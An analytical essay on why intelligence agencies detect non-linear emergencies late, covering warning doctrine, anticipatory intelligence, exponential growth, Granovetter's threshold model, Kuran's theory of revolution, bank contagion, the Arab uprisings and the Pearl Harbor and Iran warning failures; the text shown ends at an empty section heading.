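# Why intelligence analysis misses non-linear emergencies, and how anticipatory methods try to detect them early

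## What intelligence warning is, and what makes an emergency non-linear

Intelligence warning means telling a government about a serious threat while there is still time to act. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, traces its origin as a separate discipline to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Through the Cold War, American warning analysts worked mainly on the threat of a sudden conventional or nuclear attack by the Soviet Union. An army has to move troops, fuel and ammunition before it invades, and observers can count them.

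A revolution, a financial crash or a pandemic can grow out of causes that looked minor at the time, at a pace nobody chose. Such emergencies are non-linear, meaning that their size or speed is out of proportion to the changes that set them off. Intelligence services tend to detect them late.

### From a question to a report

A White House official might want to know whether protests over bread prices could bring down the government of a country that hosts an American naval base. Whether the 18 US intelligence agencies and offices take up the question depends first on how it ranks against other demands. The *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a January 2021 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out the ranking process. The President and the National Security Advisor set the top tier of priorities. Cabinet secretaries and agency heads submit their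 own needs, which senior experts on each topic weigh. Only the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, can change the list, but can do so at short notice when a new issue comes up. Agencies then tag their collection requirements and analysis with codes from the list, and the priorities also inform their budgets.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls this framework "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing American intelligence. The framework also has an obvious drawback for warning, because a country that ranks low on the list will probably have few sources and analysts assigned to it when its bread price doubles.

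If the question ranks high enough, it enters a cycle that the U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides into six steps, starting with setting priorities. Collectors then gather material from human contacts, intercepted messages, satellite images and public sources such as newspapers. Technical staff translate, decode and sort it. Analysts judge what it means and write a finished report, which briefers deliver to the official. The official's reaction feeds an evaluation that may start another round. In practice the steps overlap, and an impatient reader may ask for the raw reports before any analyst has worked on them. In this scheme, warning is part of the analysis step rather than a separate one, and analysts add it "when appropriate".

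### Current reporting, estimates and warning

The bread protests could appear in quite different kinds of report. Current intelligence covers what happened yesterday and what it means today. Its best-known form is the President's Daily Brief. According to the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence and Counterintelligence* from American Foreign Relations, the brief tends to get the most attention because it deals with immediate events.

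An estimate looks further ahead. The National Intelligence Council, which writes National Intelligence Estimates, describes them as the agencies' most authoritative written judgments, covering the likely course of future events and its implications for US policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes a participant in the estimating process who insisted that estimates "are not predictions of the future" but considered judgments of where an issue is likely to go, sometimes including more than one outcome. An estimate on the country with the naval base might conclude that its government will probably survive the next two years.

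That judgment could be sound and a warning could still be needed. If the base has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, there is a one in five chance of losing it, and somebody should have a plan for that. For Proctor, the central difference is that most analysts try to say what is most probable, while a warning analyst asks what is possible, how anyone would know it was coming, and who has the power to act.

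Beyond that, there is little agreement on what warning is. Strategic warning usually means notice of a serious threat early enough for leaders to change policy or prepare, but writers disagree about where it stops and tactical warning starts. A 2017 US Defense Department handbook classed warnings as strategic if they came months to years ahead, operational if days to weeks, and tactical if hours or less. Proctor argues for dropping these labels because a cyber attack and a demographic shift develop at very different speeds, and because offices can use fixed time limits to claim work they want or avoid work they don't. Drawing on existing literature and consultations with practitioners, he instead sorts warning into four functions, based on how people come to be surprised.

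Exploratory warning is the search for threats that nobody is watching and the regular review of threats that were set aside. In the bread case, an analyst doing this work notices that the country imports nearly all its wheat and that its cities have many unemployed graduates. The findings help decide whether to assign anyone to the problem.

Once they are on it, transition warning begins. Analysts write out several ways the government might fall and derive indicators from each. Indicators are observable signs, chosen in advance, that a given development is under way, such as soldiers refusing orders or banks limiting withdrawals. Analysts then watch for the government's fall to shift from possible to probable. Dynamic warning takes over during the crisis, when commanders need to know which port the crowd is marching on and whether to move the ships tonight. Explicit warning is needed throughout.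 Someone has to tell a particular person who can act, in words that person will not mistake for routine reporting, and has to be persuasive. Henry Kissinger, as National Security Advisor, reputedly told his intelligence staff, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me."

Proctor offers this vocabulary as a basis for later research and did not test whether services that organise themselves this way warn any better. He plots how near a threat is against time, and observes that one of the models behind the vocabulary, the Defense Department's, implies a steady climb, with the room for decision shrinking at an even rate. That assumption matters a good deal for non-linear emergencies, because real threats can take other paths. A threat can stay flat for years and then rise sharply after a single trigger. It can also rise quickly and stay high until people stop listening to warnings, as with an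 economy that has been a month from collapse for three years.

He also criticizes the traditional idea that a threat equals capability plus hostile intent. That definition works for an army but not for a pandemic, which has no intent, or for a crowd whose members want different things.

### Three ways to be out of proportion

In a linear process, doubling the cause doubles the effect. Three features can break that rule, and each can occur without the other two.

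Growth can accelerate when the amount added depends on the amount already there. An unpaid credit card balance of $1,000 at 2 per cent a month grows by $20 in the first month and $40 in the thirty-sixth. No single month brings a sharp change, and the debt stays with one person.

A system can have a tipping point, a level at which a small further change moves it into a different state. For example, a household circuit may run a kettle and a toaster together, but adding a heater trips the breaker. The heater draws no more power than the kettle, but it trips the breaker because the other two appliances are already running.

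A disturbance can also spread through connections. Suppose a train with a jammed door leaves twenty minutes late. Its driver is then late to take out another train, and passengers miss their connection to a third. By evening, the total delay is many times twenty minutes, even if no single delay is longer than the first.

Each of these features makes warning difficult in a different way. Accelerating growth is visible in the early figures, but only if someone calculates the rate of increase as well as the total. A threshold is harder to anticipate because the figures may look steady until it is crossed, so the analyst has to know or guess where it lies. To anticipate spread, the analyst needs a map of the links, which even excellent knowledge of the place where the trouble started will not supply. Large emergencies usually combine all three. A pandemic multiplies, travels along air routes,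 and becomes a different sort of crisis when hospitals run out of beds.

An event can also be a terrible surprise with none of these features. A long-prepared invasion is enormous, but so were the preparations.

### Complicated and complex systems

Non-linear emergencies arise mostly from complex systems, but intelligence officers often use the word "complex" loosely. Josh Kerbel, who teaches at the National Intelligence University and was previously an analyst at the CIA and several other agencies, complains in *Coming to Terms with Anticipatory Intelligence* (2019) that his colleagues treat it as a synonym for "complicated".

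A complicated system, in his usage, may have thousands of parts, but an engineer can understand it by taking it apart, studying each piece and adding the pieces up again. The same input gives the same output, as in a jet engine. A complex system, such as motorway traffic, has many parts that affect one another, so the whole behaves in ways that studying each part alone would not reveal. One driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and a jam forms where there has been no accident. The jam then moves backwards along the road while the drivers in it are trying to go forwards. This is called emergence, which means new behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions among its parts, without central direction.

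Complexity and non-linearity are related but distinct. A circuit breaker is a simple device that responds non-linearly because it trips at a sharp threshold, and a complex system may stay stable for decades. The two often occur together in politics and economics because so many things there are connected and nobody knows all the connections.

Kerbel's main example is the Arab Uprisings, the wave of revolts that began in Tunisia in late 2010 and spread to Egypt and beyond. He argues that even the deepest knowledge of Tunisia and of Egypt, held by separate teams, could not have revealed the regional event. He writes that emergent behaviour arises "unpredictably but not unforeseeably". Nobody could have predicted the trigger or the date, but an analyst could have studied the conditions that had been building up and asked what they might lead to. This is plausible, but Kerbel names no analyst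 who did so in 2010, and it is much easier to see afterwards that conditions were ripe for revolt.

Kerbel's argument about habits is more convincing. The Soviet Union was closed and fairly self-contained, so intelligence services could learn to treat their central problem as complicated rather than complex, by dividing it into parts, studying each in depth, and projecting the results forward. Critics inside the services object that the world has always been complex. Kerbel agrees, but replies that the Cold War hid this complexity. The Iranian revolution of 1979 and the collapse of the communist governments in 1989 suggest that the Cold War did not hide it well.

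### Anticipatory intelligence and the official wording

Kerbel wants anticipatory intelligence in addition to the older approach. He defines it as foreseeing "potentially emergent developments" that stem from an increasingly complex security environment, through "the cultivation of holistic perspectives". This means analysts should look at how the parts of a situation might affect one another and try to imagine what could result before it takes shape.

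Kerbel distinguishes foresight from forecasting. He defines foresight as imagining how a wide range of conditions might combine, for example by playing out a crisis as a game. Forecasting, for him, extends known trends into the future, in a straight line "by definition". His account of foresight is useful, but he defines forecasting too narrowly. A forecast usually means a probability or value for a stated future outcome, reached by any method. An epidemiologist who predicts next month's cases from a model of contagion is forecasting, even though the predicted curve is far from straight. The sounder distinction is that foresight involves working out a range of possible futures, without necessarily assigning a probability to any of them.

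He says official usage has confused these ideas since about 2012, when people with little exposure to complexity science joined the effort to define the new field. The resulting definition was built around "emerging trends". He objects that a trend is an established pattern, so it cannot be emergent. The distinction matters because analysts who look for trends will find changes already under way, and may overlook a quiet country where the conditions for a sudden crisis have built up.

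The published strategies only partly support Kerbel's view. *The National Intelligence Strategy of the United States of America* (2014), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gave anticipatory intelligence the task of warning about "emerging issues and discontinuities". A discontinuity is a break in a trend, which is close to what Kerbel is looking for. The strategy also states that small, local actions "can have disproportionate and enduring effects" and that groups can form and achieve their goals without central leadership, which is a fair description of emergence. But it also lists trends among the things to watch, and it uses "foresee" and "forecast" side by side without defining either.

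The complaint fits the next edition far better. The office's 2019 *National Intelligence Strategy of the United States of America* defined the field as work on "new, emerging trends, changing conditions, and underappreciated developments". It explained foresight as "identifying emerging issues" and forecasting as "developing potential scenarios", whereas Kerbel would place scenarios under foresight. Even so, the 2019 edition included the underlying idea. It referred to alternative futures, cascading events, and weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs that mean little by themselves.

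The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2023 National Intelligence Strategy* (2023) no longer uses the terms "anticipatory intelligence" and "emerging trends". The office's web page *What is Intelligence?* still presented it as the current strategy in July 2026. The 2023 text promises "strategic foresight", early warning of threats that cross borders, and a capacity to "model and forecast potential cascading effects" of, for example, disease and financial crises. This sensibly joins forecasting and cascades, two ideas that Kerbel keeps apart. But anticipatory intelligence was one of seven named missions in the 2014 and 2019 strategies, with its own list of tasks, and the 2023 strategy has no equivalent. A strategy document can't show whether the agencies do less of the work as a result.

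Proctor describes the disagreement as being between a school concerned with emerging threats and one concerned with complexity. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who wrote a history of strategic warning, reject the term and argue that it damages the warning function. They want warning to remain a job for specialists.

### How to judge a warning method

Any method of early warning has to be judged by how many emergencies it catches, how many false alarms it raises, and how much lead time it gives.

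The share of emergencies caught is not enough to judge a warning method, because an office that warned about every country every day would miss none. The method must also be judged by its false alarms, which are warnings that no emergency follows. The share of warnings that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often such emergencies happen in a given period. If governments fall in one of every hundred country-years (a country-year is one country watched for one year), a method might catch eight in ten falls and wrongly flag one in ten quiet years. Over 1,000 country-years, it would catch 8 of the 10 falls and raise 99 false alarms, so about one warning in thirteen would be correct. Writers on warning disagree about how much this matters. Proctor cites the view that leaders forgive a false alarm far more easily than a missed disaster, and also the view that repeated false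 alarms dull their reactions. The count of false alarms can also be too high, because a warning that leads a government to prevent a crisis will look like a false alarm in the records.

Lead time, the interval between the warning and the event, conflicts with both of the other measures. Early signs are ambiguous, so an early warning is more likely to be wrong and less likely to persuade anyone to act. As Proctor notes, by the time the evidence is strong enough to convince, there is often little room left to decide anything. How much lead time is enough depends on the response. An embassy can evacuate its staff in days, while building a vaccine plant takes far longer. It also depends on how the emergency grows. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, a warning that comes one week later leaves health officials with about five times as many cases.

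## How linear reasoning misreads systems that can change suddenly

Kerbel traces the late detection of non-linear emergencies to the way analysts think. His Cipher Brief essay *How To Think in—and About—a Post-Analytic World*, written after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, sets out four rules of linear thought. Additivity holds that a whole equals the sum of its parts, so analysts can study the parts separately and add up what they find. Identifiable cause and effect holds that a careful observer can trace how X led to Y and Y led to Z, at least in retrospect. Repeatability holds that a system will keep behaving as it has in the past. Proportionality holds that small inputs have small results and large inputs have large ones.

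All four rules hold fairly well for a tank factory. An analyst can multiply the number of production lines by the output of each, and the total will probably be about right next year too. Kerbel believes the rules also worked well enough for understanding the Soviet Union.

Other systems violate the assumptions of linear reasoning. Two medicines that are safe separately can be dangerous together, so their effects don't simply add up. In a lake, the fish affect the weed, the weed affects the water and the water affects the fish, so a biologist may be unable to say which change began the lake's decline. When a virus returns to a town after an epidemic, many people are immune, so the second outbreak may differ from the first. An effect can also be disproportionately small or large. A thermostat cancels most of the effect of an open window, while a microphone too near its own loudspeaker can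 amplify a cough into a howl.

Kerbel wants analysts to add four rules of "synthetic" thought for such cases. First, a whole can be more or less than the sum of its parts. Second, causes may be hard to identify even afterwards, and any input has side effects. Third, a complex system does not repeat itself, so analysts should be wary of analogies such as a "new Cold War" with China. Fourth, effects are often out of proportion to their causes, because a system can absorb a large shock or amplify a small one. He says the goal should be better questions, not definitive answers. The rules are largely negations of the old ones. They give an analyst reason to distrust a sum or an analogy, but the calculation that should replace it depends on the system.

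### Growth that looks slow

Growth by doubling is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a crop fungus has infected 1 per cent of the number of fields that would cause a food shortage, and the number of infected fields doubles every three months. The hundredfold increase needed to cause a shortage takes 6.6 doublings (the logarithm of 100 to base 2), or about 20 months.

An analyst who extends the latest increase in a straight line gets a very different answer. The fungus went from 0.5 to 1 per cent over the last quarter. At half a percentage point a quarter, the remaining 99 points would take 198 quarters, or about 50 years.

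Revising the estimate as new figures arrive helps less than one might hope:

| Months from now | Level reached | Time left, by straight line | Time actually left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 50 years | 20 months |
| 3 | 2% | 25 years | 17 months |
| 12 | 16% | 2 years 8 months | 8 months |
| 15 | 32% | 13 months | 5 months |
| 18 | 64% | 3 months | 2 months |

The straight-line estimate is too long every time, and it becomes roughly right only when little can still be done. Replacing a crop variety or building up grain stocks might take a year. An analyst relying on the estimate would see no urgency until it was too late for either.

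People make a similar mistake when they judge growth by eye. Wagenaar and Sagaria showed this in experiments published in 1975, in which participants continued an exponential series intuitively. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a later paper, summarises the result. When the true series followed *y* = *e*^(*bx*), the participants' answers followed *y* = α*e*^(β*bx*), with α at or slightly above 1 and β typically below 0.2. They understood that the series was multiplying, but they typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone with a β of 0.2 would treat the fungus as if it grew by 15 per cent a quarter instead of 100 per cent, and would expect the shortage in a little over eight years. That is a better estimate than 50 years, but still useless for planning. As the later paper's title indicates, giving people more data points did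 not improve their extrapolations.

According to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people misjudged the rate much less when they saw growth presented as a decreasing series, whether in numbers or graphs. Even so, only about a quarter of those who saw numbers met the statistical standard. A warning office could use this method to report that a crop fungus has infected one field in 800, then one in 400, then one in 200.

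The coronavirus pandemic let psychologists repeat the test on a real emergency. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports an experiment in which participants estimated the total number of cases on each of five days in March 2020 that had just passed. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their average estimates formed nearly a straight line. They underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent on average, even though it had already happened and was in the news every day.

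*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, which tested 122 people during the epidemic, found the largest underestimates when a graph had a linear scale and showed a later stage of the outbreak. Predictions came close to the target in some conditions when the graph had a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the number by a fixed amount, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* distinguishes arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual errors, which it can't. It also reports that people greatly overestimate their own accuracy.

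An analyst with a spreadsheet need not rely on intuition, but has to decide whether to fit a curve or a line. The curve can also mislead, because its 20-month estimate assumes a constant doubling time, just as the line assumes a constant increase. Real growth runs into limits, as when a fungus runs out of susceptible fields. If each doubling took a month longer than the one before, the shortage would arrive in a little over three years. So Kerbel's rule of repeatability covers both the error of expecting any pattern to last and the error of choosing the wrong one.

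### A crowd of one hundred

When a system has thresholds, even a correct growth rate may not help, because nothing has to be growing before the change. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people milling around in a square. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99.

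Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and then the person with threshold 2 does too. The riot grows by one each time until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the same window breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter and the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter observes that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker with solid citizens looking on in the second, although the crowds differ only by one point in one person's threshold.

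Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the crowd with thresholds at or below *x*, and *r*(*t*) the share rioting at step *t*. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the riot stops growing when it reaches a level where *F*(*r*) = *r*. A small change in *F* can remove a stopping point, and the riot then grows until it reaches the next one, which may be much higher.

Granovetter shows that this can happen without a contrived crowd. He gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, then varied only the spread. As the standard deviation increased towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumped to nearly 100. A poll that tracked citizens' average willingness to protest would have shown no change.

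A crowd's average interest in acting can even suggest the wrong outcome. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), revisiting Granovetter's model, note that a crowd with a strong interest in acting may stand waiting for someone to throw the first rock. The crowd in Granovetter's example riots in full, even though its average threshold of 49.5 indicates a much weaker interest.

Chance also affects the outcome. Suppose a whole city has the mix of thresholds that produces the full riot, and crowds of 100 form from it at random. Granovetter calculates a 37 per cent chance that a crowd contains nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots, and a further 14 per cent chance that it contains one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so only that person riots. Just over half of all crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter. Two cities with identical populations could see very different amounts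 of rioting, and an analyst who tried to explain the difference by their housing or policing would be looking for a cause that didn't exist. Additivity, proportionality and identifiable cause all fail in this model, although every person in it follows one simple rule.

### Revolutions and hidden preferences

In a dictatorship, people have good reason to conceal their thresholds. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on this point in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). People have a private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, and a public one, which they show to neighbours and the police. In his model, someone choosing which side to support in public considers the discomfort of pretending and the reward or punishment for supporting that side, which depends on how many others openly support it. The model leaves out the wish to change the government, because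 one person's support makes almost no difference to the outcome.

Each person will join open opposition once it reaches a certain size, and those who dislike the government most will join first. If many people are close to joining, a minor event can start a chain reaction in which each person who joins prompts others to follow. Until then, the same people applaud at rallies, and the government looks secure to everyone, including its opponents.

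Kuran collects evidence that revolutions have surprised people who had strong reasons to anticipate them. Lenin said in Switzerland, weeks before the Tsar fell in 1917, that his generation would die before Russia had its revolution. In September 1977, with demonstrations already under way in Iran, a CIA study called the country an island of stability and concluded that the Shah's police could handle the unrest. The Shah left 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, had also told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to end the unrest. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after his permission to stay in France expired the following spring.

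Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argues that East Europeans hid their dislike of communist rule and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. The communist governments did try to find out what people thought. The Czechoslovak government issued a bulletin of opinion research and reminded researchers not to show it even to friends. A government could learn from such research that people were unhappy, but not how many neighbours each person would need to see protesting before joining them.

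It is hard to recover what people expected before a revolution, because the revolution brings old grievances into the open and gives historians plenty of causes to choose from. People who join late also portray themselves as long-standing opponents, according to *Now out of Never*. Surveys from before the event avoid this problem. In a West German series reproduced by the German Historical Institute, 6 per cent of respondents in 1989 said they absolutely expected German reunification in the foreseeable future and 17 per cent said probably. Reunification happened the following year. The combined share had risen from 7 per cent in 1983 to 23 per cent, so the public had noticed that something was changing, but most people still did not expect the result. The survey is only indirect evidence for Kuran's argument, because it asked about reunification and not about revolution in the East.

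The historian Stephen Kotkin offers a rival to Kuran's account. He describes 1989 as an implosion of the ruling establishment, in which organised opposition mattered little outside Poland, and calls East Germany "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found this argument stridently revisionist. If Kotkin is right, analysts looking for early warning should watch officials and state finances more than crowds. But both accounts describe a cascade, in which each person who abandons the system makes it easier for the next to do so.

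### From one bank to the next

Kotkin's comparison with a bank run has a long history in the theory. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* records that the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on similar models at about the same time as Granovetter, listed bank runs and political revolutions among their applications. Even depositors who trust their bank will withdraw their money if enough others do, because no bank can repay everyone at once.

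Losses can also pass between banks without any panic. Suppose Bank A fails and repays its lenders 40 cents on the dollar. Bank B had lent it $10 billion, so B loses $6 billion. B had only $5 billion of capital (its assets minus its debts), so it fails too. Bank C had lent B $8 billion and, at the same rate of repayment, loses $4.8 billion. C also started with $5 billion of capital, so it survives with $200 million. But C owns $20 billion of the same kind of mortgage securities that B's administrators are now selling. If those sales push the price down by 1 per cent, C loses its remaining capital. Other banks that hold these securities also lose money, even if they never dealt with A, B or C.

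An examiner who had visited each bank separately would have found B and C solvent, with capital to spare. The danger came from the loans between banks and from the assets that several of them held in common. The outcome also depended on a threshold. If B had started with $7 billion of capital, it would have absorbed the loss, and administrators would not have contacted C.

The first losses in the 2008 financial crisis were on American home mortgages. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund with about 1 per cent of its assets in Lehman's debt, announced that its shares were worth less than the dollar investors had paid for them. Many people had treated such funds as no riskier than a bank account. They began withdrawing money from similar funds, which then had less to lend to ordinary companies that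 borrowed for a few weeks at a time to pay their bills.

Kerbel writes in The Cipher Brief that all four linear rules contributed to the surprise. Additivity hid how one sector, American mortgages, could endanger the whole system. The search for clear chains of cause and effect left analysts unprepared for effects that spread in every direction. Repeatability encouraged a belief that the system would keep working as before, and proportionality made it hard to believe that the collapse of one institution could endanger the rest.

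The 2008 financial crisis shows how assuming repeatability can mislead. In March, the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, and the immediate danger passed. Anyone who reasoned from that case in September would have wrongly expected Lehman Brothers to be rescued too.

Lehman's collapse is a weaker example of an effect out of proportion to its cause. Kerbel treats it as a relatively small input, but Lehman had more than $600 billion in assets and its bankruptcy was the largest in American history, so its failure was small only compared with what followed.

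More seriously, Kerbel quotes no intelligence report from 2007 or 2008, so we cannot tell whether analysts reasoned as he describes or were not looking at the banking system. Financial regulators mainly oversaw American mortgage lending, and an intelligence agency may miss a crisis because nobody gave it the job of watching. Kerbel's rules describe very well how somebody could have misread the banking system, but he has not shown that they explain why the intelligence agencies did.

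### Were the Arab uprisings foreseeable?

On 17 December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after police confiscated his goods. President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali left Tunisia within a month, and Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, fell on 11 February. Kerbel attributes the failure to warn mostly to additivity, which kept analysts from seeing how ripe for change the region was as a whole. Proportionality then made it hard for them to imagine that one man's act could lead to upheaval in several countries.

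Middle East Forum's 2011 essay *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* says it was clear that Arab regimes were deeply unpopular and had serious economic and demographic problems. Many academics had concentrated on explaining why undemocratic rulers lasted so long, which was reasonable, since Muammar al-Qaddafi had been in power since 1969. Good Authority's *Explaining the Arab uprisings* adds that by 2011 neither demonstrations nor hostility to Mubarak surprised anyone in Egypt. A Hoover Institution commentary says the surprise was in the timing and speed of the uprisings.

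A fair standard for having foreseen the uprisings would be a text from before December 2010 that described revolt spreading from one Arab state to another, gave a reason to expect the spread, and was specific enough for an official to plan around. Knowing that people were unhappy would not be enough, because they had been unhappy for decades. Requiring the text to name the month would be too strict, and Kerbel doesn't ask for that.

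At least one text described the mechanism and geographical pattern of the 2011 Arab uprisings in advance. In a 1998 passage quoted in Shamaileh's *Never out of Now* (2019), Kuran wrote that a shock which led a few people to voice their grievances might start a bandwagon and bring down an Arab government. Its fall might then encourage hidden dissidents in other Arab states and fuel a "domino effect" through much of the region. This view went against most scholarship of the time, and it supports Kerbel's claim that someone could foresee the event without predicting it.

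The warning would also have been hard to use, because it described what may happen without giving a probability, country or date. An official who read it in 1998 could have planned for the loss of a friendly government in Cairo, and that plan would still have been useful in 2011. But twelve quiet years followed the warning, and in 2004 the official could not have known whether to keep anyone working on the plan. People also quote this passage because it came true. Judging how good such foresight is would require collecting the warnings of regional revolt that came to nothing too, which Kerbel has not done.

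Anne Wolf's *How Erroneous Beliefs Trigger Authoritarian Collapse* (2024) gives a stronger reason to suspect hindsight. She argues that most explanations of Ben Ali's fall rely on "retrospective determinism", in which scholars list the existing conditions and conclude that the regime had to collapse. Many of those conditions were old. Repression had been much worse in the 1990s, Tunisia had been through severe droughts before, and Bouazizi was not the first Tunisian to set himself on fire. Other Arab countries had the same grievances, and some had higher unemployment. Wolf used recorded telephone calls, interviews and written testimony to reconstruct Ben Ali's last day in power, and she rejects the popular belief that the army sided with the protesters.

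On her account, the regime fell on 14 January because of mistakes. A security official defected because he wrongly believed that Ben Ali was at the airport to flee the country. Ben Ali then decided to join his family on a plane to Saudi Arabia, thinking he would soon be back. Many people took his departure for an escape, and his prime minister reluctantly assumed power.

Wolf accepts that the regime was decaying, which made such rumours easier to believe, but she distinguishes decay from collapse. If the official had understood why Ben Ali was at the airport, the president might have stayed. Since his fall set off the wider revolts, the region might then have remained quiet under the same conditions that writers now call ripe. This weakens Kerbel's example, though it doesn't refute his argument that analysts should study the conditions rather than the trigger. Conditions that can lead either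 to a regional uprising or to another ten years of Ben Ali's rule justify a contingency plan, but they don't show that an analyst who expected calm was reasoning badly.

The same trigger also had opposite effects in different places. Shamaileh used opinion surveys in Sudan from around the time of the Tunisian and Egyptian revolutions, and found that criticism of the government fell. He argues that Sudanese people now thought an uprising more likely and, after a long and recent civil war, feared what it would bring. He also corrects Kuran on what people conceal. Citizens of a dictatorship may know that their neighbours are angry but can't see whether those neighbours would risk acting. An analyst who looked at the region as a whole, as Kerbel recommends, would still have needed detailed knowledge of Sudan to assess it correctly.

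### Extrapolation, missing information and chance

Non-linear models also produce forecasts, such as the estimate of 20 months for the fungus, although Kerbel's narrow definition of forecasting leads him to say that nobody could have forecast the Arab uprisings. Granovetter says his model aims "to predict" how many people will end up on each side, and if the thresholds are known, it does so exactly, even when the number jumps suddenly. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) extends Kuran's theory with computer simulations of many artificial citizens, to find out which conditions make a political cascade more or less likely.

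A non-linear model can also give a probability when it can't give a definite answer. Granovetter gives an example in which each gathering has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a large riot. A town with one gathering then has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a large riot, while a city with ten has only a 35 per cent chance. A police chief can use these probabilities to decide how many officers to keep on call, even though nobody can say which gathering will become a riot. Kerbel's definition doesn't settle whether human forecasters can give reliable probabilities for real political events, which has to be measured.

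Part of the error therefore comes from extrapolation, which better arithmetic can correct, and part comes from missing information. *The current debate over U.S. intelligence is missing the larger problem* (Kerbel, 2013) argues that the difficulty of understanding complex issues lies in thinking rather than in collecting secrets, since good public data on them is plentiful. That seems right for mortgages and epidemics, but it is wrong for revolutions if Kuran is right that people deliberately hide the decisive facts. With a broader perspective, an analyst would know that thresholds matter but not what they are. Confidential surveys or well-placed informants might reveal a little more, though people may not know their own thresholds until they have to decide whether to join a revolution.

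The remaining obstacle is chance, and some systems are impossible to forecast beyond a certain time, whatever the method. If any small error in the starting data doubles every three days, then even with an excellent model, cutting the initial error to a tenth makes the forecast useful for only ten more days. That improvement might take years of work and a lot of money. The last hours of Ben Ali's rule were even harder to forecast, because the outcome depended on what one official happened to believe.

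Chance can also make prediction easier. Macy and Evtushenko changed Granovetter's model so that people behaved a little randomly instead of following their thresholds exactly. Cascades then became less sensitive to small differences between crowds, and so more predictable, presumably because someone who joins slightly early can fill a gap like the missing threshold of 1. Real people surely behave somewhat randomly, so Granovetter's example of the single altered threshold may exaggerate how much one person can change what a crowd does.

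## Why organisations miss or set aside the signs

An intelligence agency can fail to warn even when its analysts reason well about growth and thresholds. Another department may hold the crucial report, or the report may contradict what the agency told ministers last month or resemble many earlier ones that came to nothing. Much of what scholars know about such failures comes from studying surprise attacks, because governments hold inquiries after them and publish the files. A planned attack need not be non-linear, but the agencies that missed these attacks also have to notice revolutions and epidemics.

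### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied the best-known case in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American officials had a great deal of evidence before the attack. Codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including one from September 1941 in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu which ships lay in which part of the harbour. On 27 November the Navy Department sent the Pacific Fleet an explicit war warning.

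Wohlstetter used "signal" for evidence that points to a particular danger and "noise" for evidence that is irrelevant or misleading. Noise surrounded both of these signals. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and the November message named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii. The army commander on the islands expected sabotage, so he kept his aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier for Japanese pilots to hit.

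The message about the harbour was obviously important after the attack, but beforehand it was one item among thousands, and collecting more material would have added noise as well as signals. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, generalises from this line of work that accurate signals will already be somewhere in the system before any significant intelligence failure. If so, an inquiry will always find a memo that somebody should have read, and that memo is little evidence of how badly the office performed. To judge performance, the inquiry would also need to count the similar memos about attacks that never came.

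### A belief that no evidence could refute

In Iran, an assumption about the Shah misled analysts more than noise did. The political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed the CIA's performance for the agency after the Shah's fall in 1979, and later published the review in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He found that analysts expected the Shah to use his army to the full if the opposition became a serious threat. When the protests grew during 1978 and the Shah held back from an all-out crackdown, the analysts concluded that the protests could not be that serious.

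Analysts believed that the Shah would use force if the protests seriously threatened him, and that force would work. Almost any news from Tehran would have fitted this belief. If the protests stayed small, he had no need of force. If they grew and he still held back, analysts could conclude that he was not worried. Only his fall could prove them wrong, and by then it would be too late for a warning.

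Jervis did not think it was foolish to believe the Shah would stay in power. The Shah had crushed an uprising in 1963, and he was hiding his cancer. But the analysts didn't notice how little their reassuring evidence was worth. Early in 1978, they could have written down how many weeks of spreading strikes without a crackdown would count as a sign of weakness. That might have made them less confident that he would stay, though it would not have told them when he would fall.

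In 1962, the CIA's estimates office, run by Sherman Kent, judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kent said his office missed the Soviet decision to do so because it "could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake", a remark Jervis quotes at the start of his chapter *Adventures in Intelligence*.

### Why each cure has a cost

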